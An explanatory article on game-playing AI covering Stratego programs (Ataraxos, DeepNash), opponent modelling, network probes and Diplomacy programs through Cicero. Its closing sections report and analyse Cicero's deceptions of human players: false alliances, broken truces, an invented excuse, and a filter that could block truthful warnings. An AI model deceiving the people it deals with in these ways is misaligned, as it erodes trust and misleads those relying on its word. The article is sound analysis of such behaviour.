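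- x′ = (x + ηy)/(1 + ηα)
- y′ = (y − ηx)/(1 + ηα)

The terms ηy and −ηx are the players' responses to each other. On their own, they would make play spiral away from the equilibrium, but dividing by 1 + ηα pulls it back. Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²)/(1 + ηα), which is below 1 only if η is less than 2α/(1 − α²), or roughly 2α when the penalty is weak.

| Penalty strength α | Update size η | Distance from equilibrium, per round |
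|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Shrinks 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Grows 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Shrinks 0.5% |

A strong penalty therefore allows large updates, but it also distorts the strategy. In the one-bet poker game, suppose the reference strategy chooses each action half the time. With a penalty strength of 1, player 1 ends up betting 75% of his winning cards and bluffing with 44% of his losing ones, when he should bet all the winning cards and bluff with half the losing ones. With a strength of 0.1, he bets almost all his winning cards and bluffs with half his losing ones.

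Ataraxos's training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, which improve it quickly, then reduces both to make it more accurate. Over about 42,000 rounds, the move network's penalty fell from 0.05 to about 0.002, and its learning rate, which helps set the size of the updates, fell to a twentieth of its starting value.

The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved rapidly at first but soon stopped varying its play, which limited further learning and often made it easy to exploit.

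There is good experimental evidence that training settled down in Stratego, although the matching-pennies calculation doesn't prove that it would. Sokota and colleagues saved 22 versions of the program during training and had each pair play at least 2,000 games. Later versions generally beat earlier ones. If training had been going in circles, some later versions should have lost to much older ones.

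### Searching without listing every possibility

To search, Ataraxos has to estimate what the hidden pieces are. There are too many possible arrangements to track one by one, so it uses a third neural network, called a belief network, to predict the hidden pieces from what a player has seen. The developers trained this network on games that the finished program played against itself, where they knew the identity of every piece. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can quickly sample arrangements that would be likely if the opponent played like Ataraxos.

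Before each move, the search works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of possible arrangements from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, it draws about 50.
2. Try every legal move against every sampled arrangement, and let the move network play the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. Average the move network's estimates of the resulting positions to get a value q(a) for each move a, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1.
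4. Give each move a new probability proportional to [π(a)^0.02 · ρ(a)^0.002 · e^q(a)]^(1/0.022), where π(a) is the move network's probability and ρ(a) is the random reference's. Then pick a move at random using these probabilities.

Step 4 applies the same kind of update the program made during training, but only to the current decision. Suppose the network and the reference both assign equal probability to two moves. If the search finds that one raises the chance of winning by one percentage point more than the other, Ataraxos will choose it 71% of the time. With an advantage of 2.5 points, that rises to 91%. Ataraxos still randomizes when moves are close in value, which keeps it hard to predict.

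The table shows how much each part of the search contributes in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead normally means scoring about 64%.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with guesses that assume random play, instead of the belief network | 2148 |
| Search without the pull toward the move network's strategy | 1733 |

Search without that pull is much worse than no search, because it finds moves that exploit the move network's quirks but fail against other opponents. Unsafe subgame solving in poker can fail for a similar reason.

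The full search takes about 1.3 seconds per move on one high-end graphics processor, so Ataraxos plays faster than people do. But because the search imitates a single training update, extra computing time eventually stops helping.

### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won 15 Dutch championships as well as his four world titles, and he has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first in the world. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, for a total of $1,300.

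Ataraxos played under much tougher conditions than DeepNash had on Gravon. Niemeijer knew he was playing a program whose strategy wouldn't change, so he could reuse any trick that worked. Vincent de Boer, the former champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer over 20 games. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, said that results between top players are usually very close, because everyone has to take risks. If the two had been equally good, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. Its true score against Niemeijer was probably between about 73% and 97%. Both estimates assume the games were independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer adapted as he played. But his adapting should have hurt the program,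 and he still won only once. The Ataraxos website has replays of all 20 games.

Ataraxos then played 40 games against people attending the 2025 Stratego World Championship and won 38. DeepNash had won 19 of 28 at the same event two years earlier. The attendees varied in strength, so the Ataraxos games are weaker evidence about the very best players, but they make it unlikely that the program beat Niemeijer only because his style suited it.

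Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which gives each player only eight pieces and rewards bluffing and risk-taking more than the standard game does. It played three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. The belief network wasn't ready for the first three series, so the program played them without search.

| Opponent | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
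|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (ranked 4th) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (ranked 3rd) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer's first series was close enough that luck could explain the result. The result of the second was much clearer, even though he had already played 50 games against a program that used the same setups and a similar style.

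### How Ataraxos bluffs

The players who faced Ataraxos noticed that it bluffs differently from people. It uses some common human bluffs sparingly, but makes bluffs that people consider far too risky.

It is also hard to read in general. Its moves reveal less about its pieces' ranks than human players' moves do, and its setups are less predictable. It often puts strong pieces near the front, and it puts the Flag in a back corner more often than human players do, although they consider that spot hard to defend. About two-thirds of its setups surround the Flag with Bombs. The rest don't, so an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs can't be sure the Flag is inside. It also flips each setup left to right at random.

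When Ataraxos is losing, it stalls and harasses the opponent's pieces, which some players consider rude, and it takes gambles that they find arrogant. It is also more willing than people to accept an early draw if continuing would put it at a disadvantage, as it did in the eleventh game against Niemeijer. Players said it seemed uncannily lucky, with the right piece always in the right place.

These are players' impressions, and Sokota and colleagues don't report how often Ataraxos bluffed or how often its bluffs worked. One would expect a program that hides its pieces well to seem lucky, because an opponent who can't tell what a piece is will often be surprised by it.

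### What it cost

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Their estimate relies on one DeepNash developer's memory of how long training took, but even a large error would leave DeepNash far more expensive. Both figures cover only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

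Part of the saving came from a simulator that processes millions of moves per second, but Ataraxos also needed much less training data. It trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and on about 50 billion examples, compared with 5 to 10 trillion.

### Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five stacks of cards in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a limited hint about that teammate's cards, discards a card or tries to play one.

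The program set a new record with every number of players from two to five. The table shows how often it got a perfect score over 10,000 games.

| Players | Average score with search | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

In Hanabi, all players share one score, so misleading a teammate only loses points. With these different payoffs, the training method that produced bluffs in Stratego produced a program that gives its partners useful information. But the partners were all copies of the same program, so they could rely on signals that a human teammate might not understand.

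The Chinese card game dou dizhu combines both situations. One player, the landlord, plays against two allied peasants, who can communicate only through the cards they play. Over 10,000 deals, with the programs swapping roles, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.20 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.015.

### Generals.io without human games

A second team soon got a similar result in a faster game. In Generals.io, players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. They see only the squares next to their own territory, so they can hide an attack or pretend to attack elsewhere. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play it by self-play in seven days on four graphics processors. They borrowed some of Ataraxos's techniques, including training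 only on the moves with the most surprising results.

Their program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public server. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It didn't use search or a separate belief network, but part of its network seems to have learned to guess where the enemy base is. On turns after the two sides had met but before the base was visible, this part focused most strongly on the correct area 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

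An earlier program by Straka and Schmid began by imitating expert players and received extra rewards that its designers chose by hand. It reached the top 25. Ataraxos started from random play and learned only from wins and losses. It beat the earlier program in 22 of 23 games, and its one loss was due to a connection failure.

This shows that a program can reach the top of Generals.io without imitating people. It doesn't show that imitation held the earlier program back, because the new one also had a different network and a much faster simulator, and Straka and colleagues didn't test the effect of imitation separately. They did test the hand-designed rewards, which helped early in training. Programs with those rewards led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48.

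## What human input did these systems have, and what do they know about their opponents?

None of the poker and Stratego programs trained on records of human games, but people shaped all of them in smaller ways, by choosing bet sizes, designing the networks' inputs, looking for weaknesses and patching mistakes. Whether any of this could have taught a program to bluff depends on what people supplied.

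### What people supplied

Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus's techniques use no expert knowledge or human data. That is nearly right for the blueprint. They based most of its bet sizes on those that leading programs used most often in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and an optimization algorithm chose some of the early ones. These choices probably brought in little human play, because every competitive hold'em program of those years had computed its strategy with some form of CFR, as Brown and Sandholm note in the Pluribus paper.

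The claim is less accurate for the match itself. Each night, Libratus used the professionals' most common first-round bet sizes to decide which gaps in the blueprint to fill, so human behavior did affect the finished strategy, but only through those bet sizes. Sandholm and Brown (2017) explained in *Science AMA Series*, a Reddit question-and-answer session, that Libratus never looked at its opponents' cards, even after a hand had revealed them. They had also agreed with the professionals that Libratus would ignore how long its opponents took to act, though the professionals were free to study its timing.

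Pluribus had less help. Its self-play used no games by humans or earlier programs. Brown and Sandholm thank eleven people for playing against it in early testing but don't say what changed as a result.

DeepNash had the most. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, worked with the developers from June 2021, and they used the weaknesses he found to improve later versions. They also wrote several corrections that applied only during play, which Perolat and colleagues describe in their supplement:

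- **Rare moves.** The program dropped any move with a probability below 3% and rounded the rest to multiples of one-sixteenth. Without this, an opponent could shuffle pieces around and wait for a blunder. A player who makes 1,000 moves with a 0.1% chance of a disastrous one each time will make at least one in 63% of games.
- **Repeated threats.** The trained network liked to threaten a weaker piece by stepping back and forth. People found this annoying, and it sometimes turned a winnable game into a draw, so the developers limited it. They also made the network's input show a draw as closer than it really was.
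- **Obvious mistakes.** A two-move lookahead removed moves that looked bad even if the hidden pieces were as favorable as possible. It affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon.
- **Forgotten clues.** The network saw only the last 40 moves, so the developers added a memory of attacks that a piece had passed up. It assumed that a Spy would always attack a known Marshal (10). It also assumed that a Marshal would attack a known General (9) or Colonel (8), and a General a known Colonel, if nothing could recapture the attacker. When a piece declined such an attack, the program crossed that rank off its list of possibilities.

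Neither the lookahead nor the memory rule noticeably raised DeepNash's win rate against a copy of itself without them. The developers kept them because they seemed to prevent mistakes that had shown up in games against people.

Sokota and colleagues used no fixed dataset for Ataraxos, which generated all its training data by playing. Three people helped with playtesting, feedback and other matters. The designers also chose what information the networks received, and provided far more detail than DeepNash's designers had, with 487 grids of numbers instead of 82. Many of the 487 record things that Stratego players watch for, such as which pieces have protected others. In training, the designers declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the actual limit of 200, because this produced a stronger program. They suspect the shorter limit discouraged slow play.

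### Could any of this have taught bluffing?

To learn bluffing from people, a program would need examples of them playing weak hands strongly, or some reward for doing so itself. Libratus received the sizes of the professionals' bets but not their cards, so it couldn't have distinguished a bluff from a bet with a strong hand. It had also finished computing its blueprint before the match.

The list of allowed bet sizes affects how often a program bluffs, since larger bets support more bluffs, but it doesn't require the program to bet with bad cards. In the one-bet game from earlier, the rules fix a single bet size, and CFR still went from random play to bluffing with about half its losing cards. That example involved no testers, patches or earlier programs, so it is better evidence than any of the famous matches that a program can learn to bluff without being instructed to.

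Ataraxos's input features come closer, because they highlight behavior that can reveal a piece's identity. A network given information about which pieces have threatened which others will more easily learn which threats look convincing. But the features describe a bluff and an honest threat the same way, and the network learned which to make only from the results of self-play games.

DeepNash's memory rule affects bluffing directly. Suppose one of its Scouts stands beside a revealed, unprotected 8 and moves away. An attentive opponent will conclude that the piece isn't the 10. Without the rule, the network's input would no longer show this forty moves later, and DeepNash might use the same Scout to impersonate the 10. Perolat and colleagues observed that the rule worked mostly by tracking what people could infer about DeepNash's own pieces, and that it prevented some inconsistent bluffs.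 Human knowledge therefore probably made DeepNash's bluffs more believable, but it didn't create them, because the rule only edits the network's input and the network learned how to respond to that input from self-play.

Human testing is harder to dismiss as a source of human input. Developers who keep the changes that help against a champion are selecting for programs that beat people, partly by bluffing convincingly. Perolat and colleagues don't list everything they changed after de Boer's feedback, so some of those changes may have improved DeepNash's bluffing. Still, a report that a version is weak in some position carries very little information compared with billions of games of self-play. It could help developers choose between two training methods, but it isn't detailed enough to determine how often a network should chase an 8 with a Scout.

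### What the programs compute about the other player

All four programs must cope with cards or pieces they can't see, and they do so by different means.

| Program | What it computes about hidden cards or pieces | Whose behavior it assumes | Adapts to its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | What each possible hand is worth to the opponent | An opponent who picks the most damaging reply | Slightly, through bet sizes |
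| Pluribus | The probability of each possible hand | Its own calculated strategy for the opponent's seat | No |
| DeepNash | Which ranks each piece could still have | Almost nobody's, since it relies on the rules and the memory rule | No |
| Ataraxos | A sample of likely arrangements | Its own | No |

The entry for Libratus leaves out the unsafe solving it does once per hand, which assumes that the opponent has been following the blueprint. Libratus comes closest to modeling individuals when it works out responses overnight to players who kept betting one particular size. Brown and Sandholm concede that these responses could count as exploitation, though they say that "to a first approximation" Libratus did none.

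Pluribus allows for opponents who change how they play after its search stops, but the four strategies it gives them are all versions of its own blueprint rather than strategies learned from watching people.

DeepNash has no explicit opponent model. Its input contains only deductions that follow from the rules, apart from the memory rule. Early in a game, an unrevealed piece that has moved one square could be any of a player's 33 movable pieces, so the input gives it a 24% chance of being a Scout (8 in 33) and a 3% chance of being the 10 (1 in 33). These figures are the same whether the piece has been moving toward a Colonel or away from a Miner. If it then moves two squares in one turn, the chance of a Scout rises to 100%. The network itself has to infer what a piece is likely to be from whether it approaches or avoids other pieces.

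DeepNash's input includes the same calculation for its own pieces, which shows what the opponent can deduce about them. Ataraxos receives similar information, along with a record of how its own pieces have behaved toward the opponent's. Pluribus calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it might hold. All three therefore track how much they have revealed, which matters because a bluff can work only while the opponent can't rule out the strong hand or piece. In Stratego, for example, a Scout that has moved several squares in one turn can't pass for the 10, because only Scouts can move that way.

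Ataraxos goes furthest in interpreting its opponent's behavior. Its belief network, trained on the program's own games, has 57 million parameters, about four times as many as the network that chooses moves. When Niemeijer moved a piece, the belief network estimated what the piece would probably be if Ataraxos had moved it. The search then simulated the following moves, with Ataraxos's own network choosing for both sides. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting values describe self-play, whoever the opponent is. The only adjustment they made for human opponents was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the belief network during training so that it copes better with unfamiliar positions.

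Guessing this way raised the rating by about 70 Elo points over guesses that assume random play, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Both ratings come from games against a fixed program. They show that Ataraxos's assumption is useful against opponents like itself, but not how accurate its guesses are against people.

### Three kinds of opponent model

A program can predict its opponent in at least three ways:

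- A **model of people** predicts what human players, or one particular player, will actually do. It needs observations of them.
- A **model of a rational opponent** assumes that the other player will make the best available reply. It needs only the rules and enough computation.
- A **model of oneself** assumes that the other player would do what the program would do in the same seat. It needs only the program's own strategy.

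The one-bet game shows how the models differ. Player 1 bets 2 chips into a pot of 2, and player 2 must call or fold. Suppose player 1 is a timid person who never bluffs. The table shows how player 2 would respond under each model. Here, the model of oneself is the poorly trained strategy from the previous section, which bets 75% of winning cards and 44% of losing ones.

| Player 2's model | Estimated chance that a bet is a bluff | Response to a bet | Average loss per hand to the timid player |
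|---|---|---|---|
| This particular person | 0% | Always fold | 0 |
| A rational opponent | 33% | Call half the time | 0.5 chips |
| Her own poorly trained strategy | 37% | Always call | 1 chip |

Player 2 does best with the model of the person, but it is also the riskiest. If the timid player notices that she always folds and starts betting every card, she loses 1 chip a hand. With the rational model, she never adjusts to his timidity, and after a thousand honest bets she still treats a third of them as bluffs. But she never loses more than 0.5 chips a hand on average, whatever he does.

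When a player assumes that others play as she does, her predictions are only as good as her own strategy. The poorly trained strategy bluffs slightly too often for the number of winning cards it bets, so player 2 expects too many bluffs from others and calls too much. As training brings her strategy closer to equilibrium, this error shrinks and her predictions approach those of the rational model. This seems to be the case for Ataraxos, whose self-model was good enough for it to beat Niemeijer, though its search did badly when it relied on that model without restraint.

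None of the four programs contains more than a trivial model of people. They could still bluff people successfully because, as in the one-bet game, bluffing at the equilibrium rate doesn't depend on predicting the opponent.

Other programs do adapt to individual opponents. *AlphaExploitem* describes a poker program that uses past hands to find an opponent's weaknesses. The program trained against a league of versions of itself and learned to exploit flawed players that researchers had written by hand for Kuhn and Leduc poker. So a program can learn to model a particular opponent without records of human play, at least in small games.

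Language models also adapt to their opponents, though they start from a huge amount of human writing. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had language-model agents play long sessions of Texas hold'em. Agents with a lasting memory learned to predict specific opponents and moved away from standard play to exploit them. Their adherence to the conventional tight-aggressive style was 67%, compared with 79% without such opponent models. That style is a rule of thumb rather than an equilibrium, although Lin and Hou treat it as game-theoretically optimal. Agents without memory never developed a model of their opponents.

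### Looking for beliefs inside the networks

Libratus and Pluribus calculate their estimates about opponents explicitly, so researchers don't need to search for them inside the programs. DeepNash might have learned to estimate its opponent's pieces without being explicitly trained to. Researchers could test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact, such as an opponent's cards, from a network's internal activity. No published study appears to have probed DeepNash or Ataraxos's move network this way.

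Research on networks with memory gives a general reason to expect such estimates. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks of this kind as they learned to act on incomplete information. As training went on, their internal states carried more information about the probabilities of hidden facts relevant to good decisions and less about irrelevant ones. Networks that captured more of the relevant information also earned higher rewards. Those tasks weren't contests against a bluffing opponent, but the Generals.io program described earlier did learn from self-play in a contest, and it focused on the enemy's hidden base far more often than expected by chance.

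*IRumAI* (2026) reports the closest test in a card game, using a program that learned Indian rummy by reinforcement learning. Over 6,000 games against three simple programs, a probe predicted the opponent's cards from the network's activity. Its top 13 guesses included 47.2% of the opponent's cards, compared with 37.3% for card counting, which treated every unseen card as equally likely. The network had therefore picked up some information from the opponent's behavior, but part of this may just be memory of the cards the opponent took from the open pile. Every player sees those cards being taken, yet the card-counting method as described gives them no extra weight.

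A successful probe also doesn't show that a network uses the information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to read language models' estimates of opponents' strategies and private cards, and found a gap between those estimates and the models' actions. Networks can also learn such information without self-play. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) recovered the strength of poker hands from a network built like a language model and trained on recorded hands.

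*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) studied OpenAI's self-play program for the video game Dota 2 and found signs of subgoals in its network minutes before the program acted on them. These were the program's own subgoals, not its estimate of the other team's.

None of these studies tests whether a program estimates what its opponent currently thinks it holds, which is the estimate most relevant to bluffing. Ataraxos would be a good program to test because its code is public and a new copy is cheap to train. A probe could check whether its move network tracks how likely an opponent is to mistake a given Scout for the 10, beyond what the network's input already provides.

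## Why did Diplomacy programs need human data?

A Diplomacy program trained by self-play without human data dominated other programs when copies of itself were also playing, but it was only ordinary in games with people, even when nobody could send messages. Diplomacy players need allies, and allies have to know what to expect from one another. Researchers at Meta overcame this by training on records of human games. Their best-known program, Cicero, also negotiated in English, and people still disagree about whether it lied.

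### Strategies that don't fit together

The Lemonade Stand Game shows what can go wrong with more than two players. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes a version in which three players each pick one of twelve spots around an island, every day for 100 days, without communicating. Customers are spread evenly around the island. If each customer buys from the nearest stand, a player's income is the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction, and the three incomes add up to 24.

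The spots are numbered like the hours on a clock. Stands at 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, because each player earns 8 and nobody gains by moving. So do stands at 1, 5 and 9, and stands at 2, 6 and 10. Players who each work out an equilibrium alone can all calculate correctly and still choose different ones. One might expect 12, 4 and 8 and set up at 12, another might expect 1, 5 and 9 and set up at 1, and the third might expect 2, 6 and 10 and set up at 2. The player at 1 would then earn only 2, while the others would earn 11 each. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

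Brown and Sandholm point out that this can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Each equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, so strategies from two different equilibria still form an equilibrium together. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 can pick any of his optimal strategies, and player 2 doesn't need to know which.

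Extra players also make alliances possible. If two lemonade sellers always set up opposite each other, at 12 and 6 o'clock, the pair share 18 and the third earns 6 wherever she goes, no matter how well she calculates.

Pluribus beat professionals at poker without human data, even with six players at the table. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Cicero, suggests that this may be because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate. In Diplomacy, players can hardly avoid cooperating, because a single unit attacking a defended province without support fails.

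| | Italy attacks | Italy supports Austria's attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria attacks** | Standoff | Austria takes the province |
| **Austria supports Italy's attack** | Italy takes the province | Nothing happens |

A support order works only if it names the exact move that the other player makes. When two countries attack a shared enemy, either one can move while the other supports it. If both mainly want the enemy gone, both arrangements are equilibria. As with choosing which side of the road to drive on, a player who has learned one convention will keep failing with partners who have learned the other.

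### DORA, trained without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how far self-play alone could go. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in one turn, so their program, DORA, can't consider them all. One neural network proposes a short list of promising combinations for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then looks for an equilibrium among the listed options using regret matching, the same update rule as in CFR. It also tries changing the orders of a few neighboring units at a time and adds any improvement to the list. Both networks start random and learn from the results.

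DORA first learned a two-player variant, France against Austria, which has the same map and the same enormous number of possible orders. In 26 games against top human players, who could practice against it beforehand, its average score was 78% after a correction for luck. So the number of possible moves wasn't what made human data necessary. However, a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 86% of the time.

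They then trained DORA on the full seven-player game, without messages. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their supply centre count divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. The table shows how one copy of a program scored against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games. The "human-started" program used DORA's basic training method but began with networks trained on human games. Throughout training, it took its suggested moves from the human-trained network.

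| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

In the last two rows, two versions of DORA each did badly when surrounded by copies of the other, even though they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points. A difference in skill can't explain this, because both lost when outnumbered. Each version probably learned its own conventions during training for who attacks and who supports.

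### Staying close to human play

One obvious alternative is to imitate people. A network can learn to predict human moves and then play them, but such a network usually plays worse than the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a compromise called piKL. Each player in the program's calculation tries to maximize

u(π) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

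Here π is the player's strategy, u(π) is its expected score against the other players' strategies, and τ is the imitation network's prediction of what a person would do. The sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far π differs from τ. A larger λ penalizes that difference more heavily. The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

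Suppose people in Italy's position support Austria's attack 90% of the time and launch their own attack the other 10%. If both options are worth the same, the formula keeps those percentages for any value of λ. piKL thus handles equilibrium selection by following human custom when the scores favor neither option. It departs from custom when the gain is large enough relative to λ. If attacking is worth 0.05 more (five percentage points of score), the program attacks about 15% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94% when λ is 0.01.

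DeepNash and Ataraxos used a similar penalty, but to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, so their reference strategy could be arbitrary or random. In piKL, the reference has to come from people, because the program uses it to work out what they expect.

In tests on no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ set to 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored much higher in games. Lower values of λ made it play better but less like a human.

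In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built piKL into self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, so the program models the other players as a mixture of types, from those who closely imitate human habits to those who mostly maximize their score. Diplodocus itself usually plays with a very low λ, which leaves it fairly free to choose the best reply to the humanlike play it predicts from others.

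Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was present but not which country it controlled. Each program played 50 games. The ranking covers the 43 participants, both people and programs, who played at least five games.

| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
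| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. DORA, trained by self-play alone, scored 13%, which is roughly average, so it could compete with people but its skill gave it no advantage over them. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

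The penalty for departing from human play had to stay in place throughout training, because starting from human data wasn't enough. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program from human-trained networks and let self-play change them freely, it drifted away from human play and scored much worse against human-like opponents.

### How Cicero connects words to moves

Cicero plays the full game, including private conversations. Its developers obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, including 40,408 with dialogue, containing 12.9 million messages in total. They then took a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and trained it further to predict these messages.

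A language model that only imitates Diplomacy players will make plausible offers that have nothing to do with its own moves. The developers therefore trained it to write messages from an intent, a list of the orders that the sender and recipient are expected to give. During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts what every player will do, using a version of piKL whose human reference depends on the conversation as well as the board.
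2. It chooses its own orders for the turn.
3. It picks orders for the player it is talking to. From the orders that player might plausibly agree to, it takes those that are best for Cicero.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Filters reject bad messages, and Cicero generates replacements.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest plan.

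To train the language model this way, the developers needed an intent for every message in the human games. They trained a separate model to guess from the conversation what each player was proposing to do, because some players had lied about the orders they would give. If a player promised support and then attacked, using the actual orders would have taught the language model to write friendly promises when planning an attack. The developers also left probable lies out of the separate model's training data. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), they calculated for each turn how likely it was that someone would begin the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

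This "truthful" data trained only the model that labeled the intents. The language model that wrote Cicero's messages still learned from the whole collection, including the lies. Its messages were honest mainly because it received Cicero's real plan as its intent. If it had received a false plan, it would presumably have written a convincing false promise.

Cicero's filters included sixteen classifiers that checked messages for nonsense. A separate filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent, and caught 65% of them in a test. Another estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and blocked those that would hurt them, such as a message telling an enemy where Cicero was about to attack. This last filter could make Cicero less candid, because it removed true statements that would put it at a disadvantage.

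Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The developers waited until the study was over to tell opponents that they had played a program, partly because players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Only one player mentioned suspecting that Cicero was a program, after a game had ended.

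### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in the Cicero paper that they had controlled the program's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In a Reddit Q&A, the research team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie." They added that the best human players rarely lie, because lying destroys trust.

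Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, rejected this description after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. They also quote one of its developers as saying it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Their main examples are:

- **A false alliance.** As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack.
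- **A broken truce.** As France, it agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- **A broken non-aggression agreement.** As Austria, it attacked Russia despite their agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- **An invented excuse.** After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

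Cicero could have broken its agreements because its plans changed. Park and colleagues argue that this can't explain the false alliance, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it promised to protect England.

They are right that England received an assurance Cicero didn't honor, but it is less clear that Cicero planned the deception. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn, and the orders for later turns in each intent came from a model that imitated people. Cicero also had no way to represent a conditional promise, such as defending England if someone invaded. The language model may have written that promise because human players often write such things, without any connection to Cicero's plan. But the filter for messages that would hurt Cicero's position did account for how a message would influence other players, so it could let through a reassuring message to England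 and might block a truthful warning.

Cicero's lie about having a girlfriend almost certainly came from imitating human conversation. Its plans consisted of orders for armies and fleets, so they gave it no reason to mention a girlfriend.

When Park and colleagues' paper attracted press attention, Meta didn't dispute the deceptions. Meta told the news agency AFP that Cicero was "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use them in products, according to the Taipei Times (2024). This reply addressed concerns about deployment but left open whether Cicero was honest.

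*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, whatever its developers intended. It adds that a review before the project began would not have flagged Cicero, since nobody was trying to build a deceptive system.

### How often did Cicero break its word?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such behavior was in 24 new games. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero played the other countries. This time the players knew programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 games.

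Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked every message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. Software then compared what people and Cicero had said with what they did. It counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that hadn't been in their original plan.

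| | Broken commitments, per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
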